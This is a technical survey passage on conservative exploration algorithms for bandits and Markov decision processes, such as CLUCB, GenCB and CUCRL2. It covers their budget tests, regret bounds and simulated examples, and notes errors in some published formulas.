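Wu and colleagues compared five algorithms on this bandit, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point and setting δ to 1/n. In one experiment they fixed the length at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the length up to 100,000 rounds. They plotted regret per round, which is 0.1 for a learner that always plays the default arm.

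Conservative UCB had more regret than UCB when α was small, and the difference shrank as α grew. In the long runs, its regret was nearly as low as UCB's. The version that has to learn μ_0 did only slightly worse than the version that knows it. Knowing μ_0 was still an advantage at α = 1, where the constraint no longer binds, because knowing one arm's mean helps any bandit algorithm.

BudgetFirst was extremely cautious because it must build a large budget before it explores. At α = 1 it too benefited from a known μ_0, which lets it rule out the default arm from the start.

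The last algorithm was Unbalanced MOSS, from earlier work by Tor Lattimore, one of Wu's co-authors. This is the algorithm mentioned earlier that has only a final check and had much lower regret than Conservative UCB. It sets a separate regret target for each arm and meets the constraint only on average. The evidence comes from a single bandit whose default arm is the second best of five, so we can infer little from it about how the algorithms compare when the baseline is poor or there are many alternatives.

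### Linear bandits: CLUCB

A shop with thousands of products and different customers cannot treat every pairing of product and customer as a separate arm. The linear bandits introduced earlier describe each action by d numerical features, so the learner estimates only d weights. The baseline policy proposes one action per round. Kazerouni and colleagues adapt the budget test to this setting in conservative linear UCB (CLUCB).

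CLUCB keeps a confidence set for the weights, an ellipsoid around the current estimate. In each round, it finds the optimistic action, the one with the highest reward under any weights in the set. It then computes the lowest total reward that any weights in the set give for the optimistic actions it has already taken plus the proposed one. It adds the known mean rewards from the rounds in which it followed the baseline. If the sum is at least (1−α) times the baseline's return so far, it takes the optimistic action. Otherwise, it follows the baseline.

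The test requires one set of weights to account for the whole history, whereas Conservative UCB assumes that every arm is at its own lower bound at the same time. The learner also uses data on one action to learn about others with similar features, so d replaces the number of arms in the regret bound.

The proof again looks at the last conservative round. Let m be the number of optimistic rounds, counting the rejected proposal, and let Δ_l be the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action in any round. By the pessimistic estimate, the learner's error in these rounds is at most about c·d·√m, where c contains the noise level and logarithms. But the optimistic rounds also gain at least Δ_l + κ each over what the constraint requires, apart from that error. With κ now standing for α times the baseline's lowest reward in any round, the number n_b of earlier baseline rounds satisfies

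κ·n_b ≤ c·d·√m − (Δ_l + κ)·m.

The right side has a maximum of c²d²/(4(Δ_l + κ)) at an intermediate m and becomes negative for large m. CLUCB therefore follows the baseline in at most order d²/(κ(κ + Δ_l)) rounds, up to logarithms, however long it runs. (The printed statement of this result omits the division by κ found in the proof.) If Δ_h is the largest baseline gap, the constraint adds at most Δ_h times this number of rounds to a regret of order d√T over T rounds.

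When the baseline gap is the same in every round, the added regret is at most of order d²/κ. If the baseline is optimal in some rounds and poor in others, Δ_l is zero and Δ_h is large, so the added regret can reach order d²/κ².

Kazerouni and colleagues present the constant penalty as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose penalty grows with time. The difference is small because L grows very slowly, and it depends on keeping δ fixed. Du and colleagues point out that bandit papers usually set δ = 1/T, which turns the log(1/δ) in CLUCB's penalty into log T.

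In simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, CLUCB's regret per round stayed flat while CLUCB followed the baseline, then moved towards the unconstrained algorithm's. The flat phase was shorter for larger α. Over the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never violated the constraint, whereas the unconstrained algorithm violated it in a large share of rounds, especially for small α. The results are averages over 1,000 randomly drawn problems.

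### Better estimates of the same budget: CLUCB2

Garcelon and colleagues asked how much of Conservative UCB's extra regret comes from the constraint itself and how much from not having the exact budget. When they gave the algorithm the exact budget, its regret was almost the same as UCB's. The ordinary version had much higher regret because it returned to the baseline in many rounds when the budget would have allowed it to explore.

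Their algorithm, CLUCB2, changes two things. (Kazerouni and colleagues had already used that name for their variant with an unknown baseline.) First, it values past exploration at the rewards the learner actually received, minus a margin for luck. Luck partly cancels out over many rewards, so after m exploratory plays a margin of order √m is enough, whichever arms the learner played. Separate lower bounds for each arm don't benefit from luck cancelling out between arms. Suppose nine alternatives have 1,000 plays each, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and δ is 0.01. With the simplest interval of Wu and colleagues, the lower bounds together fall about 2,100 below the rewards received, while CLUCB2's margin is about 670.

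CLUCB2 also changes how the learner chooses an action. Conservative UCB and CLUCB test only the most optimistic action and play the baseline if it fails. CLUCB2 tests every action and plays the most optimistic one that passes, provided its upper bound exceeds the baseline's mean. This may let the learner collect information in rounds that would otherwise go to the baseline. In 2016, a reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper asked why their algorithm did not do this.

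In a test with ten arms, α = 0.05 and a million rounds, the new estimate alone cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, and the new choice of arm alone cut it by 12%. Together they cut it by more than 51%. Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 randomly drawn bandits, and these figures are from the one in which their method had the smallest advantage. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, nearly all of the improvement, 38%, came from the choice of action. On the joke ratings, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

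The theory does not show this advantage. CLUCB2's proven penalty is of order d²Δ_h/κ², which matches CLUCB's when Δ_l is zero and is larger otherwise. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the received-reward estimate reduces some constants, but they could not prove that the new rule for choosing actions helps often enough to lower the bound.

How a learner updates the values it assigned to past plays can matter even more. In a 2026 preprint, Cheng tested an algorithm that fixes the pessimistic value of each play when it makes the play. The learner values early plays very low because it knows little, and these low values permanently reduce its exploration budget. A modified version re-evaluates the whole history with the current confidence set and keeps the higher of the new and old totals. The new total can be lower because a newer confidence set need not lie inside the earlier one.

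Cheng simulated 200 rounds of a linear bandit with five features. When all 20 observations collected beforehand came from the baseline action, the version with fixed values returned to the baseline in 91.8% of rounds, and the re-evaluating version in 12.1%. Their average rewards were 0.1% and 1.9% above the baseline's, compared with 2.7% for the unconstrained learner. When the earlier data covered many different actions, re-evaluation reduced the share of baseline rounds from 19.4% to 0.5%. Cheng's learner does not know the baseline's mean, which makes the budget harder to estimate. Even with re-evaluation, a variant that bounds the learner's and the baseline's rewards separately, as Kazerouni and colleagues do for an unknown baseline, returned to the baseline in more than 80% of rounds when the earlier data covered only the baseline.

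### Counting the rewards actually received

If the constraint applies to received rewards, the learner can calculate its budget exactly, without confidence bounds. Du and colleagues study this setting, with a default arm that gives a known constant reward μ_0 and other arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their method, GenCB, wraps any bandit algorithm. In round t, it adds the rewards received so far from the other arms to N_0·μ_0, the total from N_0 plays of the default arm. If the sum is at least (1−α)μ_0·t, the base algorithm chooses the arm for that round. The constraint then holds even if that arm's reward is 0.

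With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, GenCB also makes nine default plays before its first exploratory play in round 10. If that play earns a reward of 1, the total rises to 5.5. The constraint requires 4.95 in round 11 and 5.4 in round 12, so the learner can explore in both rounds whatever it earns. If the play earns nothing, the learner cannot explore again until round 20. Conservative UCB would wait until round 20 in both cases, because a single reward does not lift the arm's lower bound above zero.

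Du and colleagues prove that the expected regret of GenCB is at most that of the base learner plus CΔ_b, where C does not depend on the number of rounds. As before, they consider the last round in which the learner plays the default arm. They also use the fact that the total reward from m plays differs from its expected value by order √m. For a bandit, the added regret is of order HΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)), where H is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the suboptimal alternatives. For a linear bandit, d² replaces H.

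The table compares the added regret of the algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Setting | How it values past exploration | Regret added by the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetFirst | bandit | saves enough in advance for the worst case | √(nA)/κ |
| Conservative UCB | bandit | at each arm's current lower bound | A/κ |
| GenCB | bandit | at the rewards received | HΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) |
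| CLUCB | linear | at the lowest total in the confidence set | d²Δ_h/(κ(κ + Δ_l)) |
| CLUCB2 | linear | at the rewards received, minus a margin | d²Δ_h/κ² |
| GenCB | linear | at the rewards received | d²Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) |

GenCB's penalty does not grow with time, but its bound is not better in every bandit. Adding an arm with a mean of 0.599 to the simulated bandit adds 1,000 to H, because the arm's gap to the best arm is only 0.001. In the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the same arm enters the penalty through max{Δ_i, Δ_b − Δ_i}, which is 0.099, so it contributes only about 10. GenCB's bound does not take into account that an arm almost as good as the best hardly endangers the budget.

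Du and colleagues tested GenCB on bandits with a default arm of 0.7 and 24 to 144 alternatives, whose means were evenly spaced between 0.8 and 0.2. They ran each algorithm 50 times per setting. Early on, GenCB stayed close to the baseline, as the older conservative algorithms did. Later, its regret exceeded UCB's by a constant amount but was clearly lower than that of Conservative UCB, which played the default arm more often. GenCB benefits here from a default arm that always gives the same reward.

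They also extend the approach to investors who dislike fluctuations. The constraint then applies to ρ times the average reward so far minus the variance of the rewards, where ρ is the weight on reward. Playing the default arm no longer always helps meet the constraint, because switching between arms with different means adds variance. Their guarantee requires αρμ_0 > 2, so with α = 0.1 and μ_0 = 0.5, ρ must exceed 40.

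A learner that cannot play the baseline, as in *SHPRR*, has no safe way to build up reward above the required minimum, so it must be allowed some shortfall from the start. Two recent papers on linear bandits, *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), require every action played to have a mean reward at least (1−α) times the baseline's in that round, so extra reward in one round cannot make up for a shortfall in a later one.

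## Conservative UCRL2: when exploring changes the state the learner is in

In a bandit, each play of the default arm adds κ to the exploration budget, whatever the learner did before. In a decision process, exploration can leave the learner in a state where even the baseline policy earns little for a while, so the budget may keep falling after the learner stops exploring.

### A machine that jams

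Take a machine that is either running or jammed. The operator can run it at three speeds. A jammed machine earns nothing and restarts with probability 0.08 in each step, whatever the chosen speed.

| Speed | Reward per step while running | Chance of jamming per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (the baseline policy) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Gentle | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.85 |

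At normal speed the machine runs for 50 steps on average and then stays jammed for 12.5, so it earns 50/62.5 = 0.8 per step in the long run. If α is 0.1 and the machine starts out running, the baseline policy's average total reward after 100 steps is 82, and the budget is a tenth of that, 8.2.

In step 101 the learner tries full speed. That step earns on average exactly what a baseline step would have earned, so under bandit accounting there is no loss and the budget is 8.3. But the machine is now almost certainly jammed. The learner goes back to normal speed, and while it waits for a restart the constraint requires another 0.72 in each step. The budget falls for 22 steps, to 3.0, and needs 98 steps to get back to 8.3. The learner follows only the baseline throughout.

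With a smaller budget, the same experiment breaks the constraint. After 20 baseline steps the budget is 1.8. If the learner tries full speed in step 21 and then returns to the baseline, the budget is below zero three steps later. By then no choice of speed can help, because a jammed machine restarts at the same rate at every speed. Garcelon and colleagues say the main difference from bandits is that an action may be safe when the learner takes it and still lead to states from which the learner can no longer meet the constraint.

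The bias, introduced earlier as the transient part of a policy's reward, measures the damage. If a policy has gain g and bias h, its average total reward over t steps from state s is

t·g + h(s) − (the average of h over the states it may be in after t steps).

At normal speed, the bias of the running state is 10 higher than that of the jammed state, because a jammed machine takes 12.5 steps on average to restart and loses 0.8 in reward at each step. The span of the bias is therefore 10, and the average total reward after t steps lies within 10 of 0.8t from either starting state. Each change of policy may cause such a transient loss, so the learner needs a lower bound on the gain and an upper bound on the transient for every policy it has run.

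### CUCRL2, step by step

CUCRL2, the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, adds a budget test to UCRL2. It runs in episodes, each a stretch of steps under one policy, and the learner's state does not reset when an episode ends. At the start of each episode, the algorithm does the following.

Conservative UCRL2 first builds UCRL2's confidence set of plausible processes, using data from baseline episodes as well. These data help because the learner needs to model how the machine behaves at normal speed. In Conservative UCB, by contrast, playing a default arm with a known mean gives the learner no new information.

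Next it finds the optimistic policy, as UCRL2 would. Suppose the learner has already ruled out full speed. It knows that a running machine earns 0.9 per step at gentle speed, but the data are still consistent with any jamming probability from 0 to 0.02 and any restart probability from 0.06 to 0.10. In the most favourable case the machine never jams and gentle speed earns 0.9 per step. This is more than the baseline's 0.8, so gentle speed is the optimistic policy.

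The algorithm then evaluates this policy pessimistically, by calculating what it would earn in the least favourable process in the set. It uses value iteration, starting with a value of zero for every state. In each round, a state's new value is the lowest plausible reward there plus the lowest plausible average of the old values over the next states. To find that average, the algorithm moves as much probability as the confidence set allows from next states with high values to those with low ones. After n rounds, a state's value is the least that the policy could earn in n steps from that state.

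For gentle speed, the least favourable process has a jamming probability of 0.02 and a restart probability of 0.06. The first round gives the running state a value of 0.9 and the jammed state a value of 0. The second gives 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1.782 and 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054, so the values rise by 0.882 and 0.054. The two rises get closer with further rounds, and by round 51 they are 0.678 and 0.665. CUCRL2 stops when the rises in different states differ by no more than a tolerance of 1/√t, where t is the current step. It then takes the midpoint between the largest and smallest rise as its estimate of the pessimistic gain. Here the rises converge to a gain of 0.675. The difference between the two states' values converges to 11.25, which is the span of the pessimistic bias.

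The learner's policy actually earns 0.85 per step. From what the learner knows, the policy could earn 0.9, but the learner must count it as earning 0.675. The constraint requires 0.72, so each step at gentle speed uses up 0.045 of the estimated budget, and the transient may use up another 11.25.

The reward that an episode may lose depends on its length, which UCRL2's doubling rule does not fix in advance. Late in a run, an episode can last thousands of steps. CUCRL2 therefore adds a stopping rule from *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017), whose algorithm draws a random plausible process for each episode instead of an optimistic one. An episode ends when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, or when it has lasted one step longer than the episode before it. The k-th episode has at most k steps, so the learner knows at the start the most reward it could lose.

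If the test described below passes, the learner follows the optimistic policy until the episode ends. Otherwise it follows the baseline policy for an episode, updates the model and tries again.

Capping the length of episodes increases their number. A million steps take at least 1,414 episodes, and the number grows like the square root of the number of steps. The doubling rule alone gives far fewer episodes in the long run. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) proves that the number grows only logarithmically under a variant of that rule.

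Later work suggests that the doubling rule is a poor fit for a learner with a limited budget in any case. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that learners of the UCRL2 family go through long periods of sub-optimal play even when their total regret is good. It proposes a simpler rule for ending episodes that shortens these periods considerably, and proves that the associated loss then grows only logarithmically in processes where every policy keeps visiting every state. The usual regret guarantees remain mostly intact. The rule is meant for unconstrained learners, but ending bad episodes early would help a conservative learner both reduce its regret and preserve its budget.

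### Deriving the test

Garcelon and colleagues require that the sequence of policies run so far has an expected total reward of at least (1−α) times the baseline's, from the same initial state. So that the learner can check this condition, they replace the policies' expected total reward with a lower bound and the baseline's with an upper bound.

Let T_j be the length of episode j, u_j the pessimistic gain of the policy used in it (less the tolerance of the value iteration) and w_j the span of its pessimistic bias. Whatever state the episode starts in, its expected reward is at least T_j·u_j − w_j. For episodes under the baseline policy, the learner uses the baseline's own gain g_b and span w_b. The algorithm assumes that these are known, and a later section drops that assumption. The baseline's expected total after t steps is at most t·g_b + w_b. Since t is the sum of the episode lengths,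 the constraint holds at the end of episode k if

Σ_{j<k} [T_j·(u_j − (1−α)g_b) − w_j] + T_k·(u_k − (1−α)g_b) − w_k − (1−α)w_b ≥ 0.

Only T_k is unknown at the start of the episode. If u_k is at least (1−α)g_b, a longer episode never hurts, and the learner can count the term with T_k as zero. If u_k is smaller, the worst case is the longest possible episode, which has T_{k−1} + 1 steps. The test is therefore

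Σ_{j<k} [T_j·(u_j − (1−α)g_b) − w_j] − w_k − (1−α)w_b − (T_{k−1} + 1)·max{0, (1−α)g_b − u_k} ≥ 0.

The cost of a shorter episode is never higher, so the test covers every step along the way as well as the last one.

The formula printed in the paper by Garcelon and colleagues is different. For past episodes, both the conference version and an online rendering have T_j·(u_j − g_b), without the factor (1−α). This cannot be right, because u_j equals g_b in an episode under the baseline policy, so the printed term is zero and the episode contributes only −w_b. Following the baseline would never build up any budget. Every other term in the first test is also zero or negative, so a learner using the printed formula would never leave a baseline whose bias has nonzero span.

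The proof in the appendix confirms that this is a slip, because it starts from a failed test in which each baseline step adds α·g_b, as in the form above. The appendix also includes w_k, the transient of the episode about to start, which the printed test omits. The printed test subtracts all of w_b where (1−α)w_b is enough, but this difference is harmless.

### What the test costs on the machine

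The corrected test is still extremely cautious. On the machine, a baseline episode of T_j steps adds 0.08·T_j − 10 to the estimated budget, so it lowers the estimate unless it lasts at least 125 steps. The cap prevents any episode before the 125th from lasting that long. If the learner's estimates for gentle speed stay as they are above, the test first passes after 253 baseline episodes, or about 32,000 steps. The true budget is then about 2,570, while the learner needs only around 30 to cover the planned episode.

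Most of this delay comes from deducting the span of 10 once per baseline episode. An unbroken run of baseline episodes is in effect one long episode, so its transient can lower the return by 10 only once. The extra deductions do protect the learner from a fall in the budget that the test misses. The test looks ahead only to the end of the next episode, but in the example with full speed the budget fell after the learner had returned to the baseline. The extra deductions from the first run of baseline episodes leave enough true budget to absorb such a fall. A learner could get the same protection with less delay by deducting the span once per run of baseline episodes and reserving another 10 for the return from exploration. On the machine, it could then try gentle speed after little more than 500 steps.

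A second source of caution is that CUCRL2 fixes u_j and w_j at the start of episode j and never revises them, although the learner later knows much more about the policies it tried early on. The same practice hampered one of Cheng's bandit algorithms in the previous section. Garcelon and colleagues remark that the learner could recompute the values of all past policies with the current model, and they do this in their experiments, but it breaks their regret proof. The proof relies on the difference between the bias of the state actually reached and its average over possible next states being zero on average, which is true if the bias was fixed before the transition. A recomputed bias depends on the outcomes of those transitions. The constraint guarantee still holds, since every confidence set contains the true process when the intervals hold, and a lower bound calculated from any of them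 is valid.

### The regret theorem

For rewards between 0 and 1, write κ for α·g_b, the allowed loss per step, Δ_b for the difference between the optimal gain and the baseline's, and L for a logarithmic factor. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step and its regret after T steps is at most of order

DS·√(ATL) + Δ_b·N_b + max{1, w_b}·√(SATL),

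where N_b, the bound on the number of steps spent on the baseline, is of order

√(SATL)·max{w_b, D+Υ}/κ + S²A·L·(D+Υ)²/κ².

The first term of the regret is UCRL2's regret over the episodes in which the learner follows an optimistic policy. It still holds with baseline episodes in between, because their data can only tighten the confidence sets. The second term is the loss from following a baseline that is worse than the optimal policy. The third covers bad luck during baseline steps and the transients when the learner returns to the baseline from a poor state. Υ is the worst-case diameter, a new quantity discussed next.

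All of this grows like the square root of T, as UCRL2's regret does. Garcelon and colleagues conclude from this that being conservative does not hinder learning. That is true of the growth with time, but the constraint can make the constants large. It multiplies a term of order √T by Δ_b·(D+Υ)/κ, which is large when the allowed loss is small or Υ is large.

The √T in N_b is the most surprising part. In bandits, the number of plays of the default arm does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. Here the bound on baseline steps grows without limit, which Garcelon and colleagues take as a sign that conservative exploration is harder in decision processes.

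The proof follows the bandit argument. Let X be the number of steps before the last episode in which the learner follows the baseline. The test failed at that point, so κX is smaller than the total the test has counted against the budget, which consists of three kinds of terms.

The estimation error is the difference between the optimistic and the pessimistic gains of the policies the learner tried. The optimistic gain is never below g_b, so this difference limits how far a policy's pessimistic gain can fall below g_b. Summed over X steps, the error is of order (D+Υ)·S·√(AX). This error alone would give κX ≤ c·√X, which limits X independently of T, as in a bandit.

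Transients also add a term of at most Υ or w_b for each episode, and the proof multiplies this by the upper bound on the number of episodes in T steps, √(2SAT·ln T). The randomness of the transitions adds another term, of order (D+Υ)·√T. Dividing these two terms, neither of which arises in a bandit, by κ gives the √T in the theorem.

But the proof counts the episodes and random fluctuations of the whole run, while only those before the last baseline episode matter. The limit on the number of episodes applies at every moment, so X steps contain at most √(2SAX·ln X) episodes, and the random fluctuations over X steps are of order √X. Every charge therefore grows like √X, while the budget that the constraint releases grows like κX. The budget must eventually overtake the charges, and from then on the test always passes. N_b is then at most of order S²A·(D+Υ+w_b)²/κ², up to logarithms, however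 long the learner runs. The √T thus appears to come from the accounting in the proof rather than from the algorithm. The same paper's proof for the finite-horizon case, covered in the next section, counts only the episodes before the last baseline one, and its bound on baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

A limit that does not grow with T can still be very large. On the machine, with α = 0.1, a million steps and a failure probability of 0.01, the second part of the paper's explicit bound alone is about 200 billion baseline steps, mostly because of Υ.

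### The worst-case diameter

The diameter D is the average time for the slowest trip between two states when each trip uses its best policy. The worst-case diameter Υ is the same quantity when each trip uses its worst policy. For the machine, D is 12.5 steps, the average time to restart, and Υ is 200 steps, the average time a running machine takes to jam at gentle speed.

UCRL2 can do without Υ because it only needs optimistic values. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) identifies the key observation in its analysis: if the confidence set contains the true process, the optimistic values of any two states differ by at most the true diameter, D. The optimistic calculation may choose any action and any plausible process, so it can travel from the worse state to the better one by the fastest route in the true process. That route takes at most D steps and loses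 at most 1 in each, so the worse state's value is at most D below the better one's.

The pessimistic evaluation minimizes reward over the choice of process only, because the policy is fixed. The true process is again one of the options, and in it the policy may take a long time to get from a good state to a bad one, collecting rewards all the way. The values of the two states can differ by as much as that time, which is at most Υ. CUCRL2 has to evaluate the policies it has run, good and bad, so its guarantee depends on how slowly any policy might move between any two states.

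This is why the theorem assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that every policy keeps visiting every state. Without this assumption, Υ can be infinite. UCRL2 needs only the much weaker condition that some policy leads from each state to each other one. Adding a speed at which the machine never jams would be an obvious improvement, but it would make Υ infinite and the theorem would no longer apply. A pit that some policy never climbs out of also makes Υ infinite, so the theorem is lost in both cases, although only the pit is dangerous.

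Garcelon and colleagues left open whether ergodicity and Υ are unavoidable in conservative exploration without restarts. The algorithm never uses Υ. It uses the spans w_j that it calculates, which may be far smaller. For gentle speed, the calculated span was 11.25, while Υ is 200.

### Inventory control

The main experiment is a standard inventory problem. A shop can hold up to six units of one product. Each month the manager decides how many units to order before seeing that month's demand, which is uniformly random. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit in stock, and each unit sold brings in 8. The experimenters rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean reward. Because of the rescaling, α applies to the rescaled rewards and not to the shop's profit.

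The baseline policy is a threshold rule with a target stock of 4. Its gain is 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the optimal policy, and its bias has a span of 0.651. A shop that followed it for all 70,000 steps would have a regret of about 2,660. Garcelon and colleagues ran CUCRL2 with several values of α, with UCRL2 for comparison, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

At first CUCRL2's regret grew as fast as the baseline's, because it could only follow the baseline. It then began to mix in optimistic episodes, and once its margin was sufficient, it behaved like UCRL2. It reached this stage sooner when α was larger. UCRL2 converged faster than CUCRL2 at every value of α, since it could try very poor policies at the start. In the first 15,000 steps CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 violated it in a considerable share of steps, most often when α was small.

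The baseline's small span makes this problem much more forgiving than the machine problem. Demand varies so much that one month's stock level has little effect a few months later, so a bad order does no lasting harm. The experiment therefore hardly tests the effect of actions on later states, which sets decision processes apart from bandits.

The theorem also doesn't cover this problem, because the process is not ergodic. Under the policy "never order", the shelf empties and is never refilled, so Υ is infinite. CUCRL2 still kept to the constraint, which suggests that the proof needs the ergodicity assumption more than the algorithm does.

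The proof and the experiments also use different confidence intervals. The proof's intervals allow the transition probabilities of a state-action pair to differ from the observed frequencies by a total of S·√(14A·L/N) after N visits. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2, so with seven stock levels, seven order sizes, 70,000 steps and a failure probability of 0.01, these intervals exclude nothing until a pair has had about 25,000 visits. The experiments used much narrower intervals, computed from the observed variance. For a probability of 1/7, they give a margin of about 0.19 after 100 visits. Their formula has no term for the length of the run, so it does not allow for the learner checking the intervals repeatedly. Because of this and the re-evaluation of past policies, the absence of violations is an empirical finding that the theorem does not explain.

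### Maintenance

The appendix has a harder problem, maintaining a system whose components wear out at random and share the load. Replacing a component costs money, and each maintenance operation adds a fixed cost. If all components fail, the system shuts down and the operator pays a penalty. The problem has 121 states and four actions, which would fit two components with eleven levels of wear each.

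The baseline policy replaces components when their wear reaches a threshold, but takes a random action with probability 0.3. Its gain is 0.82, and the optimal gain is 0.89. Garcelon and colleagues set α to 0.001, so one step without reward uses up the margin built up over a thousand baseline steps. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint. UCRL2 learned faster, but it violated the constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures.

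The random actions help the learner a good deal here. The baseline departs from the threshold rule on nearly a third of its steps, and because CUCRL2 adds baseline data to its model, it learns about the alternatives without drawing on its budget. The inventory baseline always orders up to the same level, so the learner sees only a few of the possible orders. An operator choosing between two baselines of similar value would do better to give CUCRL2 the more varied one.

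## Turning any learner into a conservative one

CUCRL2 has to allow for losses that continue after the policy that caused them has stopped. If the process restarts every H steps, as a web shop does with each new visitor, those losses end with the episode. An episode then works like one pull of a bandit arm, so the allowances for transients and the worst-case diameter are no longer needed.

### Conservative UCBVI

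Garcelon and colleagues treat this case in the appendix of their 2020 paper, with an algorithm that wraps UCBVI. After UCBVI chooses its optimistic policy, the algorithm evaluates that policy in a second backward pass, subtracting the uncertainty bonus instead of adding it. With high probability, the result is a lower bound on the policy's expected return per episode.

The learner then applies the budget test of Conservative UCB, using these lower bounds in place of those for the arms. Suppose V_b = 5 and α = 0.1, so each baseline episode adds κ = 0.5 to the budget. An exploratory episode with a lower bound of zero uses 4.5, which is what nine baseline episodes add. Once the learner has a lower bound of 3 for a policy, running it uses only 1.5, which is what three baseline episodes add.

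The formula in the appendix has no floor at zero, and without one the learner would wait far longer. In the gridworld described below, the proof's intervals give a bonus of more than 170 to a state-action pair tried once, although a whole episode earns at most 10. A floor is valid because rewards cannot be negative, and the regret proof assumes one when it bounds an episode's estimated loss by H. The algorithm also discards data from baseline episodes. CUCRL2 keeps this data, and keeping it here would only tighten the intervals.

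The proof follows CLUCB's, with the differences between optimistic and pessimistic values as the estimation error. Up to logarithms, the learner plays the baseline in at most order S²AH⁵/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) episodes, however long it runs. If the starting state varies, κ is α times the baseline's lowest value over the starting states, and Δ_b is the smallest baseline gap. Multiplying this bound by the largest baseline gap bounds the added regret. The printed proposition omits this last factor, which can be as large as H, although its proof includes it.

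Two of the five factors of H seem unnecessary, since summing the paper's bonuses directly gives S²AH³. The second factor of S is better justified. UCBVI's bonus only has to cover the error in estimating the expected optimal value of the next state, which is fixed for each state and action. The second backward pass evaluates the policy the learner has chosen, which depends on the same data as the estimate. Garcelon and colleagues therefore use intervals that hold for all possible values of the next states at once, and these are wider by a factor of √S.

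The test of the algorithm uses a grid of three rows and four columns, which the learner has ten steps to cross. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −20 for falling into the pit and −2 for any other move, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The baseline policy walks around the pit but reaches the goal from the neighbouring squares only half the time. With α = 0.05, ordinary UCBVI violated the constraint 83% of the time in the first 300 of about 3,000 episodes. The theorem has little bearing on a run of this length, because its explicit bound on the number of baseline episodes exceeds two billion even for the most favourable baseline, before the logarithmic factors.

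The guarantee also depends on the system really restarting between episodes. Garcelon and colleagues allow any starting state, as long as the learner sees it before choosing a policy, and they compare the learner with the baseline from that same state. Suppose we divide the operation of the machine from the previous section into ten-step episodes. A baseline episode earns 9.3 on average if the machine starts out running and 2.8 if it starts out jammed. A learner that follows the baseline for nine steps and switches to full speed in the tenth earns just as much, so it complies. But the next episode then almost always starts with a jammed machine, which lowers the requirement for that episode from 8.4 to 2.5. The learner can repeat this forever without violating the constraint, while the machine is jammed about 70% of the time instead of 20%.

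### How much budget exploration needs

Earlier proofs had to bound the number of baseline episodes separately for each new base learner, and some of the bounds were loose. In 2022, Yang and colleagues replaced these proofs with a single calculation that starts from the base learner's regret bound.

Suppose that a learner runs the policies π_1, …, π_m in its exploratory episodes. Each of them falls short of the constraint's requirement by (1−α)V_b − V^π, which is negative for a good policy. The baseline episodes have to make up the total shortfall, and each of them contributes κ. Since the constraint must hold throughout, the learner needs enough to cover the largest shortfall that occurs at any point:

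B = max over m of Σ_{j≤m} ((1−α)V_b − V^{π_j}).

Yang and colleagues call B the budget of the sequence of policies, meaning the amount the sequence needs. This differs from the exploration budget, which is what a learner has at a given moment.

The requirement (1−α)V_b equals the optimal value minus (Δ_b + κ). Substituting this turns the sum into a regret:

B = max over m of [Reg(m) − m(Δ_b + κ)],

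where Reg(m) is the regret of the m exploratory episodes. Because the process restarts, the baseline episodes in between leave no trace, and the exploratory episodes form an uninterrupted run of the base learner. Its ordinary regret bound therefore applies to them.

If that bound is C√m, the required budget is at most the maximum of C√m − m(Δ_b + κ). Setting the derivative to zero gives C/(2√m) = Δ_b + κ, so the maximum is at m = C²/(4(Δ_b + κ)²), where the expression equals

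C²/(4(Δ_b + κ)).

The bound does not depend on the total number of episodes. The m-th exploratory episode adds roughly C/(2√m) to the regret. Once this amount falls below Δ_b + κ, further exploration earns more than the constraint requires, and the shortfall shrinks.

In an example bandit, V_b = 0.5, Δ_b = 0.1 and α = 0.1, so κ = 0.05. The base learner has C = 10, which is about √A for 100 arms, ignoring constants and logarithms.

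| Exploratory rounds | Regret at most | Offset by the margin of 0.15 per round | Shortfall at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 1,111 | 333 | 167 | 167 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 375 | 125 |
| 4,444 | 667 | 667 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 | none |

The learner never needs to save more than 167 units of reward, which takes 3,333 rounds of the baseline and adds 333 to the regret. BudgetFirst saves enough to cover the regret of the entire run, because it leaves out the offset that makes the necessary savings independent of the run's length. For a million rounds, it must save 10,000 units, which takes 200,000 rounds of the baseline and adds 20,000 to the regret.

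### Saving first: Budget-Exploration

The formula leads directly to an algorithm. Budget-Exploration runs the baseline policy for B/κ episodes, with B = C²/(4(Δ_b + κ)), and then hands over to the base learner for good. Yang and colleagues prove that with high probability it satisfies the constraint and that its regret after T episodes is at most of order

C√T + C²Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)),

up to logarithms. The first term is the regret of the base learner, and the second is the number of baseline episodes times the baseline gap. Whatever the baseline gap, the second term never exceeds C²/κ, because Δ_b/(κ + Δ_b) is less than 1. Their matching lower bounds, which the next section covers, show that this simple two-stage scheme has the best possible order for many problems.

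The published pseudocode omits the factor of 1/4, so it saves up four times as much as necessary, or 13,333 rounds in the example. The omission is safe and does not change the order of the bound.

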